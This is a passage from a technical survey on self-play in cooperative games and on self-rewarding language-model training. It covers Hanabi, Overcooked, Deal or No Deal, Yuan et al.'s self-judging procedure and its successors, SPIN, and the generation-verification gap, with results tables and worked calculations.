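where $J$ is the average score, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of the policy, and $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, $\phi$ shuffles the nine equal levers for one of the players. A policy that always picks the third lever now meets a partner that may pick any of the nine, so it earns 0.11. The tenth lever has a different payoff, so no relabelling can move it, and choosing it still earns 0.9.

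Hu and colleagues applied this to Hanabi, where players can't see their own cards and give each other limited hints about colour and number. Swapping the colours doesn't change the game, so they shuffled the colours separately for each player during training. They trained 12 networks with each method, then had them play with their own copies and with one another. A perfect score is 25:

| Training method | With a copy | With separately trained partners |
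|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The networks' scores when playing with copies of themselves are almost identical, so they don't help in choosing a partner for someone else. One self-play network used a hint about a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while another network trained with the same method took that hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play removes codes that depend on a particular colour, but it still allows a code in which *any* colour hint means "play your fifth card", and one of the networks learned that code. Predicting which cards are playable helped even more than other-play alone, perhaps because it ties a network's decisions to facts about the cards.

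Twenty members of a board game club played one game with each of two bots. They averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play bot and 9.15 with a leading self-play bot from earlier work. The self-play bot had averaged 20.99 with partners from training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Such partners are easy to produce, but in this case scores with them greatly overestimated how well the bot would do with people.

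Searching for partners that make a policy fail is harder in cooperative games than in Go, because the easiest way for a partner to do this is to refuse to cooperate. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) searches for partners that expose a weakness without simply sabotaging the game. In one test, where players couldn't see each other's positions, a self-play policy scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with such a partner, because it relied on players always passing each other clockwise.

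### Cooking with people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why strangers cause more trouble in cooperation than in competition. In a two-player zero-sum game, a program can safely assume that its opponent is perfect. If it chooses a move that guarantees it 3 points against the best reply, it might get 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, the same assumption can be disastrous. The program might choose a move that earns both players 8 points if its partner replies correctly, but they might both get 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

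Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it, and both earn 20 points for each delivery. The researchers used five kitchens, some so cramped that the cooks easily got in each other's way. They recorded about 16 games of pairs of people playing in each kitchen and trained two separate networks to imitate the players. They used one imitator as a training partner for a new agent and kept the other for testing.

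Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the test imitator. Part of that drop was unavoidable, because the imitator was a weaker cook than the copy. But an agent trained with the other imitator did clearly better with the test imitator, so the self-play agents were also cooperating badly.

The results with 60 real people were similar but weaker. The agent trained with an imitator scored higher than the self-play methods in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. The overall difference was statistically significant after the researchers removed games in which people weren't trying to cooperate. With those games included, the agent's advantage over ordinary self-play was not quite significant ($p = 0.06$).

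In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited there for soup while its human partner filled the bottom one. In another, agents would only walk round a loop in one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. People learned to work around these habits but the imitator couldn't adapt, which probably explains why self-play did less badly with people than with the imitator.

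It's less clear that the agent needed *human* data. The imitator also behaved more unpredictably than a copy, so it might have helped just by exposing the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because training with a population of agents hadn't solved the problem. But their population had only three agents, all with the same network design. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent trained to handle varied conventions played with 25 people in one of the kitchens. It was the only one of four agents to beat the average score people achieved with an expert human partner. This suggests that variety can at least partly replace human data, although the evidence comes from one kitchen and the margin was barely significant ($p = 0.045$).

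Varied training partners are also of limited help if they all use good strategies. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who prefers to make tomato soup even though onion soup scores more. An agent trained with a varied population ignored this preference and added onions to the pot, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners had all been trying to score well, so none of them had ever insisted on making tomato soup.

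### Staying close to human play in Diplomacy

Another remedy is to let a system play against copies of itself but penalize it for departing from human behaviour. Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move simultaneously, suits this approach because a player can't form alliances if the others don't understand its messages.

In 2022, Meta's AI laboratory FAIR reported human-level play by a program that combined a language model with strategic reasoning. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) cites it as an example of using models trained on human data to keep a system's language from drifting away from what people can understand. A KL penalty does this by discouraging the system from diverging from a policy that imitates people.

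The two drivers on a narrow road show how the penalty can select a convention. Suppose they score 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 otherwise, and that people keep left 90% of the time, but self-play has settled on always keeping right. Under the penalty, the best new policy chooses each side with probability proportional to the human probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the average score for that side. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of keeping right falls to 23% after one update and 6% after two, so the drivers return to the human convention. With $\beta = 0.1$, it stays above 99.9%, because the reward for agreeing with the copy outweighs the penalty. The penalty therefore has to be strong enough to restore the human convention, but a penalty that strong can also keep a system from finding conventions that are better than people's.

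### Negotiating with a copy and with a person

Liao and colleagues tested language models in *Deal or No Deal*, a game in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items, which total at most 10 points. After a discussion, each player secretly submits a list of the items they want. Both players score if the two lists add up exactly to the available items, and otherwise both get zero.

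If the players' items are worth $X$ and $Y$ to them, the first player's reward is $X + \lambda Y$, and the second's is $Y + \lambda X$. The game is semi-competitive when $\lambda = 0$, fully cooperative when $\lambda = 1$, and strictly competitive when $\lambda = -1$.

The training method is simple. A model plays 500 games against a copy, and the researchers keep each player's side of the dialogue if its score was above average. They train the model to imitate those dialogues, then repeat the process for up to ten rounds. They used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already well behind GPT-4. Mean scores per game rose as follows, and the scores with people come from 1,175 games with paid online workers:

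| Version of the game | With a copy, before | With a copy, after | With people, before | With people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Cooperative | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

Scores rose 14-fold in one game and 17-fold in the cooperative game with copies of the model, but only 6-fold and 2.5-fold with people. In the cooperative game, the final scores were close, at 12.1 with copies and 11.6 with people, so the smaller multiple does not show that most of the improvement was limited to play with copies. The multiples differ so much mainly because people had already helped the untrained model score 4.6 points, for example by suggesting what to propose.

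But scores with people peaked at 11.6 and began to fall before the tenth round. By then the model reached a deal in 91% of cooperative games with a copy of itself but only 64% with people. The best possible deal averages 15 points, so even if every deal with people were the best possible, the model would average only about 9.6 points per game. Someone watching only the self-play score could easily have kept training too long.

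Most of the gain came from reaching deals more often. The untrained model reached a deal with its copy in only 6.8% of games, often failing because it invented items or contradicted what it had just said. After training, it reached a deal in over 90%. Among semi-competitive games that ended in a deal, scores with a copy tended to rise from round to round (a correlation of 0.34), while scores with people didn't (−0.04). The model had learned to follow the rules, which helped with any partner, but any improvement in its bargaining helped only when it played a copy of itself.

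After training on 300 games between people, the model scored 4.8 with human partners in the semi-competitive game, almost the same as after self-play alone. Adding two rounds of self-play raised the score to 5.7. Self-play is therefore most useful here when no outside examples are available, and it still depends on the game to score each deal.

In the strictly competitive version, where two-player theory most favours self-play, the model didn't improve against GPT-4 and failed to reach a deal in about 95% of preliminary games with people. It had learned to submit the items that the *other* player should get. Suppose two copies agree to split three books two and one. If each writes down the other's share, the lists still add up to three. But if the model plays a person who is due one book, both write "one", so the lists add up to only two and both players score zero.

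Liao and colleagues blame the small number of successful games, which let an odd habit dominate the training data. Because so few games had positive scores, they had also started keeping games that ended in a deal but scored zero. That change rewarded the copies for agreeing with each other, which gave them a shared interest in a game meant to be strictly competitive.

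## Building preference data from a model's own verdicts

Under the rules of *Deal or No Deal*, every deal has a score, but most requests to a chatbot come with no rule for scoring the response. Yuan and colleagues therefore built preference pairs from the model's own scores. Several later methods modify their procedure, usually because the model's scores proved less reliable than the first results suggested.

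### Teaching the model to judge

Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B, a 2023 Meta model with 70 billion parameters that had only been trained to continue text. They first trained it on seed data from Open Assistant, a public collection of prompts with answers that people wrote and ranked. They used 3,200 answers to train the model to follow instructions and 1,630 judgments to train it to score answers.

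Open Assistant contained rankings but no scores out of five or written reasons, so the researchers had to create them. They had a model trained only on the seed answers write a short justification and a score for each answer. They then kept the judgments that agreed with the human rankings, and discarded some with the most common score, 4, to make the scores less lopsided.

An answer can earn up to five points under the scoring prompt. It earns one point for being relevant, a second for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for usefully answering the question's basic elements. It earns a fourth if it is well organized and clearly written from an AI assistant's point of view, and a fifth if it fits the question perfectly and reflects expert knowledge. None of the five criteria directly tests whether the answer is correct.

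The wording of this rubric greatly affected the model's accuracy as a judge. Yuan and colleagues also tried a prompt that described five levels of quality and asked the model to pick one. A model trained only on the seed answers agreed with human rankings on 26.6% of pairs with that prompt, compared with 65.1% with the additive one.

### One prompt from start to finish

A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new prompts after seeing eight examples, six from people and two from earlier model output. The model in training then wrote its four answers and scored each one three times, as in this invented example:

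| Answer | First score | Second score | Third score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.67 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.33 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.00 |

B has the highest average and C the lowest, so B becomes the preferred answer and C the rejected one. The pair leaves out A and D, so their tie doesn't matter. Averaging helps because the second set of scores alone would have made D the worst answer and left the other three tied for best. If all four answers had averaged 4.00, the prompt would have produced no pair.

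The pair records only that B beat C. An average gap of a third of a point produces the same kind of pair as a gap of four points, so DPO treats a near-tie like a clear win.

Yuan and colleagues then trained the model on the pairs with DPO, and the updated model answered and judged the next batch of prompts. The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. Because the seed-trained model counts as "Iteration 1", their three iterations include only two rounds of self-judging.

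The rejected answers seem to have been essential. The researchers also tried training the model to imitate 11,254 of its own answers that had scored five out of five, without any rejected ones. It won 29% of comparisons against a model trained on the seed answers alone and lost 30%, so the extra training did not help.

### What two rounds achieved

GPT-4 judged most of the comparisons. The second column of the table compares each version with the model trained only on seed answers, and comparisons not counted there were ties. The third column gives results on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

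| Version | Won / lost against seed answers only | AlpacaEval win rate | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed answers only | – | – | 65.1% | – |
| Seed answers and judgments | 30.5% / 30.9% | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one round | 49.2% / 14.5% | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 62.5% / 9.8% | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The changes between rows are more informative than the win rates themselves, which are now outdated. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model from later in 2024 with about a ninth as many parameters, won 22.6% on AlpacaEval before any self-judging.

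The model's agreement with human rankings rose by 13.6 percentage points when the researchers added the seed judgments, which had been filtered using human rankings, but by only 3.0 points over the two rounds of self-judging. Yuan and colleagues attribute the smaller gain, which came without further examples of judging, to the model getting better at following instructions in general.

The answers also more than doubled in length. Judges like GPT-4 tend to favour long answers, so the win rates probably overstate the improvement. Blind human comparisons also favoured the later versions, but they covered only 50 prompts and the researchers did the judging themselves. The model did not improve on AlpacaEval's mathematics and logic questions, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the training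 mainly helped the model make better use of its existing knowledge.

### The outside information in the procedure

People wrote the seed answers and the rubric, and ranked the answers used for the seed judgments. Llama 2-Chat, which wrote the new prompts, had itself learned from more than a million human annotations. The researchers also used verdicts from an external model, Anthropic's Claude 2, to decide when to stop training. Every 200 steps, it compared the latest answers to 253 prompts with the previous ones.

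Yuan and colleagues left out the seed judgments to measure their effect. Without them, the model often didn't follow the scoring format, and the scores it did give were usually 4. Most prompts therefore ended in a tie or an unusable score, leaving only 541 pairs in the first round and 429 in the second. The model still improved on its starting point, but by much less than with the seed judgments.

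The rubric resembles Samuel's fixed piece advantage, because training can't rewrite it. But it is a weaker constraint than an objective count of checkers pieces, because the model has to interpret the rubric for every answer, and each round of training can change its interpretation.

### Later runs of the same procedure

Four later papers repeated the procedure, or something close to it, as a baseline for a proposed improvement. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trains the model's judging as well as its answers. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the model judge single steps of a mathematical solution. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) gives less weight to the model's rankings when they differ from its previous version's. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues,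 2025) requires two scores from within the model to agree.

The table shows scores before and after self-judging. The length-controlled win rate is an AlpacaEval score that adjusts for GPT-4's preference for long answers.

| Change | Model | Measure | Original procedure | Changed procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the judge | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | length-controlled win rate | 25.5 → 35.5 | 25.5 → 39.4 |
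| Judging steps | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | accuracy, six mathematics tests | 51.9 → 53.1 | 51.3 → 55.7 |
| Judging steps | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | accuracy, six mathematics tests | 57.1 → 55.8 | 55.9 → 60.6 |
| Agreement with the previous version | Llama-3 | accuracy, five question sets | 80.2 → 80.7 | 80.2 → 83.4 |
| Agreement with the previous version | Llama-2 | accuracy, five question sets | 49.4 → 40.1 | 49.4 → 50.5 |
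| Agreement between two internal scores | Mistral-7B | length-controlled win rate | 10.7 → 10.7 | 10.8 → 24.9 |
| Agreement between two internal scores | Mistral-7B-Instruct | length-controlled win rate | 23.5 → 24.0 | 22.1 → 35.0 |

The original procedure clearly worked in only one of these seven runs, and that run added a control on answer length. Researchers have little incentive to tune a baseline as carefully as their own method, and none of these runs used a general-purpose model as large as Llama 2 70B. Even so, the procedure doesn't reliably work on smaller models.

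The Mistral-7B-Instruct run also casts some doubt on the 2024 result. Under the original procedure, the model's ordinary win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, about as large a gain as Yuan and colleagues found. But its answers nearly doubled in length, and its length-controlled win rate barely changed. Yuan and colleagues reported only the ordinary rate, so at least some of their gain may also have come from longer answers.

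There is no settled theory yet of when the procedure should work. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives guarantees for a loop that scores each answer by its log-probability, which is quite different from writing a verdict against a rubric.

### Training the judge as well

In the original procedure, the preference pairs train the model only to write better answers, so its judging changes only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* adds a *meta-judge*, the same model prompted to compare two judgments of one answer and choose the one that follows the rubric more accurately.

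The model writes seven answers to each prompt and judges each answer eleven times. For the answer with the most variable scores, the meta-judge compares the judgments two at a time, in both orders. If judgments shown first win 60% of the comparisons overall, a win in first position counts 0.4 and a win in second position counts 0.6, to offset the meta-judge's bias toward the first position. These weighted wins determine each judgment's Elo rating, and the highest-rated and lowest-rated judgments become a preference pair. DPO trains the model on these pairs and on the usual pairs of answers.

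The paper also changes how pairs of answers are selected from the model's scores, to stop answers from getting longer. Suppose the scores range from 3.6 to 4.6 and the length control has a strength of 0.4. Answers scoring at least 4.2 then count as equally good, and the shortest becomes the preferred answer. Answers scoring 4.0 or less count as equally bad, and the longest becomes the rejected one.

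With this control, the original procedure reached a length-controlled win rate of 35.5% after four rounds, and training the judge raised that to 39.4%. The original procedure used a weaker length control in its last round, but a stronger setting raised its win rate only to 35.8%, so the weaker control doesn't explain the gap. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder requests, the procedure with judge training scored 29.1% and the original 27.3%, a difference within the margin of error.

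The judge was trained in only the first two of the four rounds because the meta-judge was becoming biased. The meta-judge favoured the judgment with the higher score in 63% of comparisons at first, and in 98% after a round of training. As a result, the judge learned to give higher scores, which made good answers harder to tell apart. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 63.2% before self-judging to 66.6% after two rounds, then fell to 63.0% by the end. Adding a meta-judge therefore helped for a while, but the meta-judge was the same model, so the model was still evaluating its own judgments.

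### Judging one step at a time

A single score for a long mathematical solution doesn't show where the solution went wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the model write six candidates for each next step and compare them in pairs. The candidate with the most wins becomes the preferred step, and the solution continues from there. The candidate with the fewest becomes the rejected step. If all six win equally often, the procedure goes back a step and tries again.

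DPO then compares two steps that follow the same earlier steps, so it can reward good reasoning even in a solution that later fails. The model also only has to pick the better of two steps. Zhang and colleagues found that models did this more consistently, and in closer agreement with people, than they scored whole solutions.

After three rounds, the 72B model averaged 4.8 points higher across six tests than with the original procedure. Much of that difference comes from two small competition sets of 30 and 40 problems, where one more correct answer raises the set's score by 3.3 and 2.5 points respectively. The 72B model solved three more problems in the first set and six more in the second. On the other four tests, its average advantage was less than one point, and the 7B model's was 1.5 points. Judging steps probably helps, but by less than the overall average gains.

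The method also starts with much more outside information than the original. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on PRM800K, a collection of human ratings of reasoning steps, and used it to choose pairs of steps. OpenAI's o1 model then wrote judgments of these pairs, and the researchers kept those that matched the reward model's verdict. The seed data also included 28,889 worked solutions, which o1 divided into steps. Training on this seed data raised the 7B model's average score from 36.1 to 51.3, more than three times the gain from the three rounds of self-judging that followed.

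### Discounting rankings that change

Two answers to the same prompt may be equally good, but the original procedure still picks a winner if their average scores differ even slightly. Wang and colleagues argue that training on such pairs makes the model overconfident, and that the errors accumulate over rounds of training. They use changes in the model's rankings as a warning sign.

In CREAM, the current model and its previous version each rank the same five answers. Five answers form ten pairs, and if the two rankings put eight of those pairs in the same order, the consistency rate $C$ is 0.8. The training loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ is then

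$$C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)$$

The second term trains the model on the same pair with the labels reversed. The combined loss is lowest when the model's implied probability of preferring $y_w$ equals $C$, so with $C = 0.8$ training stops separating the answers once that probability reaches 80%. Ordinary DPO can always lower its loss by moving the two answers further apart. If $C$ is 0.5, the pair has no effect on which answer the model favours.

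Wang and colleagues ranked answers by DPO's implied reward, which measures how much more probable an answer has become since the start of training. They didn't use written verdicts because accuracy fell in the first round when models of this size judged by prompt. Their "original procedure" in the table also uses the implied reward, so it differs from Yuan and colleagues' method.

The benefit is clearest in longer runs. After five rounds, Llama-3's average accuracy had fallen from 80.2% to 68.6% without the correction, but risen to 82.7% with it. With Llama-2, CREAM mostly prevented damage. Accuracy ended about one point above its starting level after two rounds, while a version that used a separate reward model and the benchmarks' own labels gained ten points. But with the stronger Llama-3, CREAM slightly outperformed that externally supervised version.

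It is less clear that CREAM works for the reason Wang and colleagues give. Their algorithm averages $C$ over all the prompts in a round, so a close call gets the same weight as an obvious win. In the first round, $C$ averaged only 0.39, which by the formula gives the *reversed* labels more weight than the model's own. Accuracy still rose by 1.5 points. The average may have been low partly because that round had no earlier implied reward, so the algorithm had to use the initial model's plain probabilities for the second ranking. But if training against a model's rankings can help, higher accuracy isn't good evidence that the rankings were right.

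### Requiring two internal scores to agree

A model trained with DPO can compare answers in two ways, through the verdict it writes when prompted to judge and through DPO's implied reward. When Zhou and colleagues ran the original procedure on Mistral-7B, the two methods disagreed on about half of all pairs, as would be expected by chance. Agreement on new answers didn't improve over three rounds.

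The method turns each of the two scores into an estimate of the probability that one answer is better than the other. If either estimate gives one answer more than a 70% chance of being better, a penalty pulls the other estimate towards it. DPO then uses only the pairs for which both estimates favor the same answer. The method averages the written judge's estimate over two wordings of the prompt and both orders of the answers to reduce the influence of wording and position. It also penalizes long answers.

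This produced the table's largest gain over the original procedure, raising Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate to 24.9%. The same model reached only 15.9% when trained with verdicts from Skywork, a separate reward model. Zhou and colleagues repeated the last round with each of five components removed one at a time, and each removal lowered the score by 1.1 to 2.5 points. None of the components therefore accounts for most of the gain, although these tests don't measure what each contributed in earlier rounds.

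Two scores from one network can agree and both be wrong, and penalizing disagreement could in principle lead both to the same mistake. Zhou and colleagues partly addressed this by testing the scores on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known labels. Where the two scores agreed, they were right more often than either score was overall. The method also relied partly on an outside model, the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scored the examples used to train Mistral-7B to judge.

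### SPIN and the human answers it plays against

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduces SPIN, a method that builds preference pairs without asking the model for verdicts. SPIN needs prompts that already have a human answer. The latest version of the model writes its own answer to each prompt, and training always treats the human answer as preferred and the model's as rejected. The updated model then writes the rejected answers for the next round.

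Let $\pi_t$ be the model at the start of a round, $y$ the human answer and $y'$ an answer sampled from $\pi_t$. The new policy $\pi_\theta$ minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the DPO loss with the previous model as the reference. It can also be read as a game in which the new model must distinguish human answers from the previous model's.

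Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and people give the first 70% of the time while the model gives it 40% of the time. The human answer is the first and the model's is the second in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of pairs, and the reverse is true in 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%. The remaining pairs contain identical answers, so they don't affect the update. Training therefore raises the model's probability of giving the first answer. The loss is lowest when that probability is exactly 70% if $\beta = 1$, while a larger $\beta$ means it takes several rounds to reach 70%.

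Once the model also gives the first answer 70% of the time, each kind of mismatch makes up 21% of the pairs. Any change that lowers the loss on one kind raises it by more on the other. For instance, if the bracket in the formula is 1 for half the pairs and −1 for the other half, the average loss is about 0.813, compared with 0.693 if the model doesn't change. The same argument works for any number of possible answers, so the best next policy is the current one whenever human and model answers have the same distribution.

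SPIN is self-play because the model competes with its predecessor. But the winner of every pair is the answer a person wrote, so SPIN depends on this external signal as much as self-play in checkers depends on the rules. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* accurately describes the method as needing no *additional* human-annotated data, because it reuses the examples from earlier training. Unlike the rules of checkers, those examples cover only the prompts that people answered, and they set an upper limit on the model's answers, because the person's answer always wins even when the model's is better.

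In Yuan and colleagues' procedure, the model can prefer an answer that is better than anything in the seed data, so the seed data doesn't limit it. The procedure also has no natural stopping point, because it produces new pairs whenever the model scores its answers differently, even if the answers have stopped improving or the scores no longer track their quality.

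## Checking whether the model can judge its own answers

Training a model on its own judgments helps only if the answers the model rates higher are usually better. For questions with a right answer, a short calculation shows how reliable those judgments must be at least.

Suppose a model answers a question twice, each answer is right with probability $p$, and the two are independent. Both are right with probability $p^2$, and then the judge can't choose badly. Exactly one is right with probability $2p(1-p)$, and the judge picks it with probability $q$. If both are wrong, no choice helps. The selected answer is therefore right with probability

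$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,q$$

If a model answers a question twice and each answer is independently right with probability $p = 0.6$, both are right in 36% of cases and exactly one is right in 48%. When exactly one is right, the judge picks it with probability $q$. A judge that guesses has $q = 0.5$, which gives an accuracy of 0.60, the same as no selection. Accuracy rises to 0.696 with $q = 0.7$ and 0.84 with a perfect judge, but with $q = 0.4$ it falls below that baseline, to 0.552.

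Subtracting $p$ from the formula gives a gain of $2p(1-p)(q - 0.5)$, so the break-even point is $q = 0.5$ however good the model is. The gain also depends on how many pairs are *mixed*, with one right answer and one wrong. At $q = 0.7$, a model that is right 60% of the time gains 9.6 percentage points, but a model that is right 95% or 5% of the time gains only 1.9.

### What the formula leaves out

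The two answers come from the same model, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. Its average is still 60%, but 30% of its pairs are mixed instead of 48%, and a judge with $q = 0.7$ adds 6 points instead of 9.6. Shared errors can also lower $q$, because a model that applies the wrong formula to a problem may use the same formula to check its answer.

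On subjective tasks, neither $p$ nor $q$ has a fixed meaning. Researchers usually count a verdict on an essay as right if it agrees with people, but people disagree. If two-thirds of readers prefer one essay and a third prefer another, a judge that always sides with the majority will agree with a randomly chosen reader only two-thirds of the time.

The formula also describes a single selection, whereas in self-judging, training can change the judge. Zhou and colleagues ran the original self-rewarding procedure on two 7B Mistral models. The written verdicts were right on about 50% of labelled pairs for the weaker model and 60% for the stronger. A $q$ near 0.5 would explain why the weaker model's length-controlled win rate ended where it began, although the labelled pairs weren't the model's own answers. In the stronger model, even the verdicts that agreed with DPO's implied reward became less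 accurate over the rounds.

Training can also change a model's answers without changing its verdicts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease, then trained them on a different answer to each question. The models switched to the new answers and almost never gave the old ones. But when asked to check an answer, they accepted both. A judge in that state can't choose between them. (This was ordinary training on sentences, so training on preference pairs might have a different effect.)

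### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, extended this calculation from pairs to any way of selecting answers. Let $J(f)$ be the average true score of answers from model $f$, and let $\hat{u}_g(x,y)$ be the score that model $g$ gives to answer $y$. A function $w$ turns each score into a weight. Multiplying every answer's probability by its weight and rescaling the results gives a new distribution, $f[w(\hat{u}_g)]$. The generation-verification gap is then

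$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

For self-judging, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. If the weight is 1 for answers the judge accepts and 0 for the rest, the gap is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. Selecting from pairs in the worked example gives a gap of 0.096.

The *relative* gap divides the improvement on each prompt by the largest improvement possible on that prompt. For example, going from 0.60 to 0.696 closes 24% of the distance to a perfect score. This makes strong and weak models easier to compare, since a model that is already 99% accurate can't improve by more than one percentage point.

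Researchers can measure the gap before training, which lets them separate the effect of good judgment from other causes of improvement. In one of Song and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose by more than the gap after a round of training. The model had also learned to put its answers in the format the test required.

Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had only been trained to continue text each generated 128 answers per question. Each model then judged its own answers by labelling them "Correct" or "Incorrect", by writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict or a score from 1 to 10, and by comparing them in a knockout tournament.

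On mathematics problems, the smallest models mostly had no positive gap, even though they solved some of the problems. Among the exceptions, Qwen-2 0.5B gained 3.4 points when the researchers ranked its answers by the probability of the label "Correct" and used the best cut-off. Medium and large models always had a positive gap when they reasoned before judging. With scores from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to train the model, but the absolute gap didn't.

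Trivia questions and small sudoku puzzles gave very different results. The table shows accuracy before selection and the gap, both in percentage points, for three sizes of Qwen-2:

| Model size | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7B | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72B | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

The lack of a gap on trivia isn't surprising, because a model that doesn't know who won an election can't check the answer by reasoning. The sudoku result is more surprising, because checking a 4-by-4 grid only requires looking for repeated numbers, yet only models with about 70 billion parameters gained from checking. Smaller models may not do even this simple check reliably. Song and colleagues suspect that they saw plenty of checked mathematics in training but little checked sudoku.

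They then trained four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7B to 72B, each on the answers it had accepted. On school mathematics, the gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all four sizes. In the 7B model, pass@k rose for small $k$ but fell for large $k$, so the model was losing some of its rarer correct answers. A judge that rejects unusual but correct answers would have this effect.

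A model makes partly different mistakes when it judges answers by different methods. For Qwen-2 72B, no single method gave a gap above 2.5 points, but accepting only the answers that passed three methods gave a gap of 3.7 points.

### The case that judging is easier

Language models sometimes call a question faulty when asked to judge it, but answer the same question without mentioning the fault. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) examines 646 cases in which GPT-4 did this, including one where the question has a player holding 561 club cards. The researchers picked these cases because they showed the pattern, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common it is.

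Newer models show the difference on facts too. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, a 2026 OpenAI model, for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It recalled 50% of them, but accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. Given a correct and an incorrect score, it would accept only the correct one about 70% of the time and only the incorrect one about 2% of the time. If it guessed in the remaining cases, $q$ would be 0.84.

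This result doesn't necessarily contradict the lack of a gap on trivia, because the two studies measured different things. Davidson and colleagues supplied the incorrect scores themselves, while Song and colleagues' models had to reject their own mistakes, which presumably seem more plausible to a model. Davidson and colleagues didn't test whether GPT-5.4 could improve by choosing among its own answers. They also found that the advantage depends on how often a fact appears in the training data. Models learned to recognize the invented facts before they could recall them, and the gap usually closed with more training.

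Pang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*, argue that this difference is what makes self-improvement work. They asked FLAN-T5 models to write sentences containing four given words, had people mark the sentences, then asked each model whether its sentences were correct:

| Model size | Correct sentences | Correct verdicts | Always giving the likelier verdict |
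|---|---|---|---|
| 780M | 27% | 42% | 73% |
| 3B | 39% | 54% | 61% |
| 11B | 60% | 66% | 60% |

Pang and colleagues compare the first two columns and conclude that judging is easier. But there are only two possible verdicts, so a judge can get many right without reading the sentence. The last column, which isn't in their paper, gives the score for always answering "No" for the two smaller models and "Yes" for the largest. Only the largest model beats that score. The 780M model's 42% is what it would score by saying "Yes" at random about two-thirds of the time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for their claim, and they call it preliminary.

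In Reinforcement Learning Contemplation, a model answers unlabelled questions, and a frozen copy of the starting model judges whether each answer is correct. The reward is 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". For tasks such as summarizing, the copy instead scores each answer from 1 to 10. Freezing the copy keeps its grading criteria the same throughout training. The training also includes a KL penalty.

On twelve reasoning tasks, the 780M model's average accuracy rose from 31.2% to 37.1%. Averaging the paper's results for each method over the same tasks gives:

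| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Criticizing and rewriting its answer | 25.5% |
| Choosing the best of several answers with its own judgments | 28.4% |
| Answering once | 31.2% |
| Taking the most common of 40 answers | 35.5% |
| Reinforcement Learning Contemplation | 37.1% |
| The same kind of training with correct labels as the reward | 43.9% |

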